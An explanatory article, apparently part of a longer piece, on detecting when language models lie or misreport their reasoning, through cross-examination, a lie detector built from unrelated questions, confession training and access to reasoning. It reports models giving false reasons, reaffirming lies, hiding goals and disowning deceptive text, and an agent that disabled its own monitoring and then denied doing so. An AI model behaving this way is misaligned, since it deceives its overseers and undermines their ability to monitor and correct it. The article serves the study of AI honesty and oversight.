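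DeepSeek-R1's reported disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question when the answer had changed, but they count 30,000 follow-ups, one for every planted reason. If they also asked it when the answer still included the item, DeepSeek-R1 had nothing to explain in those cases, and it may have disclosed a plausible reason in as many as 63% of the cases where the answer had changed. For extreme reasons, the figure would still be only about 7%.

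The planted reasons were also handwritten, and a model may treat a sentence about hating humans as an error in the text. One reply that disclosed the sentence called it "a highly unprofessional, emotionally charged instruction". The experiment is good evidence that a model can act on a reason in its context and then give a different one, but weaker evidence about how often models misreport reasons they came up with themselves.

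### Cross-examination

Asking about facts avoids some of these problems, because the questioner doesn't need the model to describe its own workings. In Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, one model, the examiner, questions another, the examinee, to find contradictions. The same model can play both parts with different prompts. The chain works like this:

1. The examinee answers a question with a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera."
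2. The examiner receives the claim and writes questions about it. The program puts them to the examinee one at a time.
3. The examiner receives the answers and can ask more questions, for up to five turns.
4. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it reaches no clear verdict, the program rejects the claim.

In this example, the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, and the examinee answered Hymenaeus. The examiner then rejected the claim about Hera.

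Cohen and colleagues tested the method on four sets of factual questions and compared it with asking "Are you sure?" These are the results for ChatGPT in both roles, with a majority vote among three examinations. "Caught" is the percentage of false claims rejected, and "right" is the percentage of rejected claims that were false:

| Questions | "Are you sure?", caught | "Are you sure?", right | Cross-examination, caught | Cross-examination, right |
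|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25.2 | 82.3 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| TriviaQA | 17.9 | 79.9 | 80.8 | 84.5 |
| Natural Questions | 29.1 | 85.2 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
| PopQA | 35.7 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 87.0 |

When ChatGPT expressed doubt, the doubt was usually justified, but it seldom expressed any. Specific questions caught 2.4 to 4.5 times as many false claims.

Follow-up questions also require more computation. ChatGPT asked about seven questions per examination, or about 20 for a vote of three, and Cohen and colleagues did not compare this with asking the original question 20 times. Voting may also account for some of the improvement that Cohen and colleagues attribute to follow-up questions. On Natural Questions, GPT-3's combined score for precision and recall was 68.3 without follow-ups, 68.5 with a single examination that included them, and 78.0 with a vote of three such examinations. If the version without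 follow-ups was also a single examination, nearly all of the improvement from 68.3 to 78.0 came from voting.

### What agreement and contradiction establish

Suppose a model chooses the 17:20 bus and, when asked, says that the train arrives at 17:25. The two replies can't both be right, but the contradiction doesn't show which is wrong. In the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read by hand, the examinee had answered a follow-up question incorrectly in about 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a correct claim. A contradiction also doesn't show that the model lied, since it may have guessed both times.

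Agreement between an answer and its follow-ups can also be misleading. A model that wrongly puts the arrival at 17:15 will give answers that consistently support the 17:20 bus. About 80% of the examinations that accepted a false claim included a wrong answer to a follow-up question. In one, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six, and repeated that number when the examiner asked how many it has.

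The reliability of a claim that passes cross-examination depends on how often the model is wrong to begin with. ChatGPT's claims were correct 80.9% of the time on LAMA and 45.6% on PopQA. Together with the table, these figures imply that about 6% of the claims that passed on LAMA were still false, compared with about 18% on PopQA, even though the examiner caught a larger share of the false claims on PopQA.

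Consistent answers also don't show how the model reached the first one. A model might choose the 18:20 bus because the user suggested it, then correctly calculate the arrival time only when asked. The two answers would be consistent even though the model didn't use the arrival time to choose the bus.

### Unrelated questions after a suspected lie

While cross-examination looks for errors of any kind, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, looked specifically for lies, which they defined as wrong answers to questions that the model gets right under an ordinary prompt. Direct questions were little use, since GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?" and reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of cases when asked various follow-up questions.

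The follow-up questions were a fixed set of 48 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Of these, 24 were about lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?", and 10 were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 had no clear answer, including a request to pick randomly between yes and no and a question in an invented language.

The program asks each question separately, returning every time to the point just after the suspected lie. This keeps one reply from influencing the next. It then records the replies as numbers x₁ to x₄₈ and calculates

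P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈)))

This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The researchers left the language model unchanged and fitted only b and the weights w, using lies and honest answers they had prompted GPT-3.5 to give.

The detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was close to 1 for prompted lies on new topics, and between 0.94 and 1 for four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie. It fell to 0.76 when the model played a character with a reason to lie, such as a salesperson hiding a dog breed's health problems. When the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies raised that to 0.74, but many commercial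 models don't provide those probabilities.

Pacchiardi and colleagues could not fully explain why the method worked. The detector's scores closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next replies, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.96. It could therefore flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet lied, and miss a lie if the model had since been told to answer truthfully. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. So it seems to detect a tendency to lie in the current context, and it would not catch an honest mistake.

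The detector also needs examples of known lies to set a threshold, and the best threshold differed between some of the tests. Its near-perfect results came from 2023 models that lied mostly because someone had told or trained them to, so those results are weak evidence of how well it would work on a current model that lies selectively.

More recent work shows why a single denial can't establish whether a model has a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two models that used identical text to deny having the same hidden goal, although one of them had it and was lying. A classifier that read the models' internal activity distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995, but someone who can only send prompts can't use it.

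### Getting a model to admit what it did

Current models can still misreport their own behaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that removed a monitoring tool from a program and then told its user that it had not.

Models may also disown deceptive text without knowing that they wrote it. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), researchers showed each of two models pairs of its own responses to a scenario, one of which a monitor had flagged as deceptive, without saying who had written them. Both models mostly disowned the flagged response. One accepted it in at most 8% of trials on any test, while the other was close to chance on one set of disinformation questions. Disowning the response is not quite the same as denying a lie, because each model had written both responses under different prompts and may have been predicting fairly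 accurately what it would do without the prompt that produced the deception.

Training can make admissions more common. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" when a later message requests one. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the original answer.

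Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, not of the cases in which it misbehaved. The share of misbehaviour that stays hidden is

4.4% ÷ (share of cases with misbehaviour)

The model would hide about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved half the time, and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time.

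OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confessions are therefore more useful for finding shortcuts than for finding errors the model can't recognise. They report whether the model followed its instructions, not how it reached its answer. The method also requires fine-tuning, so asking an ordinary model to confess may not produce the same results.

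### When the reasoning is hidden

Follow-up questions reveal more when the questioner can see the reasoning behind the reply. OpenAI researchers reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) that follow-up questions made misbehaviour easier to detect when a monitoring model could read both the reply and the new reasoning behind it.

Outside users often can't read a model's full reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, that model's reasoning is available only in summarised form. A summary is itself generated text, so it may leave out the detail that mattered. Several newer Claude models store their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which Anthropic says people inspecting a transcript can't read.

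Asking a model directly to write out its reasoning may fail too. Anthropic warns that some models might decline. On Claude Fable 5, an instruction to repeat or explain internal reasoning can trigger a refusal, and a developer's software may then pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanation would then come from a model that did not produce the answer.

Follow-up questions are safer when the replies can be checked against the record. Anthropic recommends telling Claude Fable 5 to check each claim about its progress against the result of an action it took in the same session, and says that this nearly eliminated invented progress reports in its tests. For the train problem, "When does the train arrive?" is a better follow-up than "How did you choose the bus?" because anyone with the timetable can check the reply.
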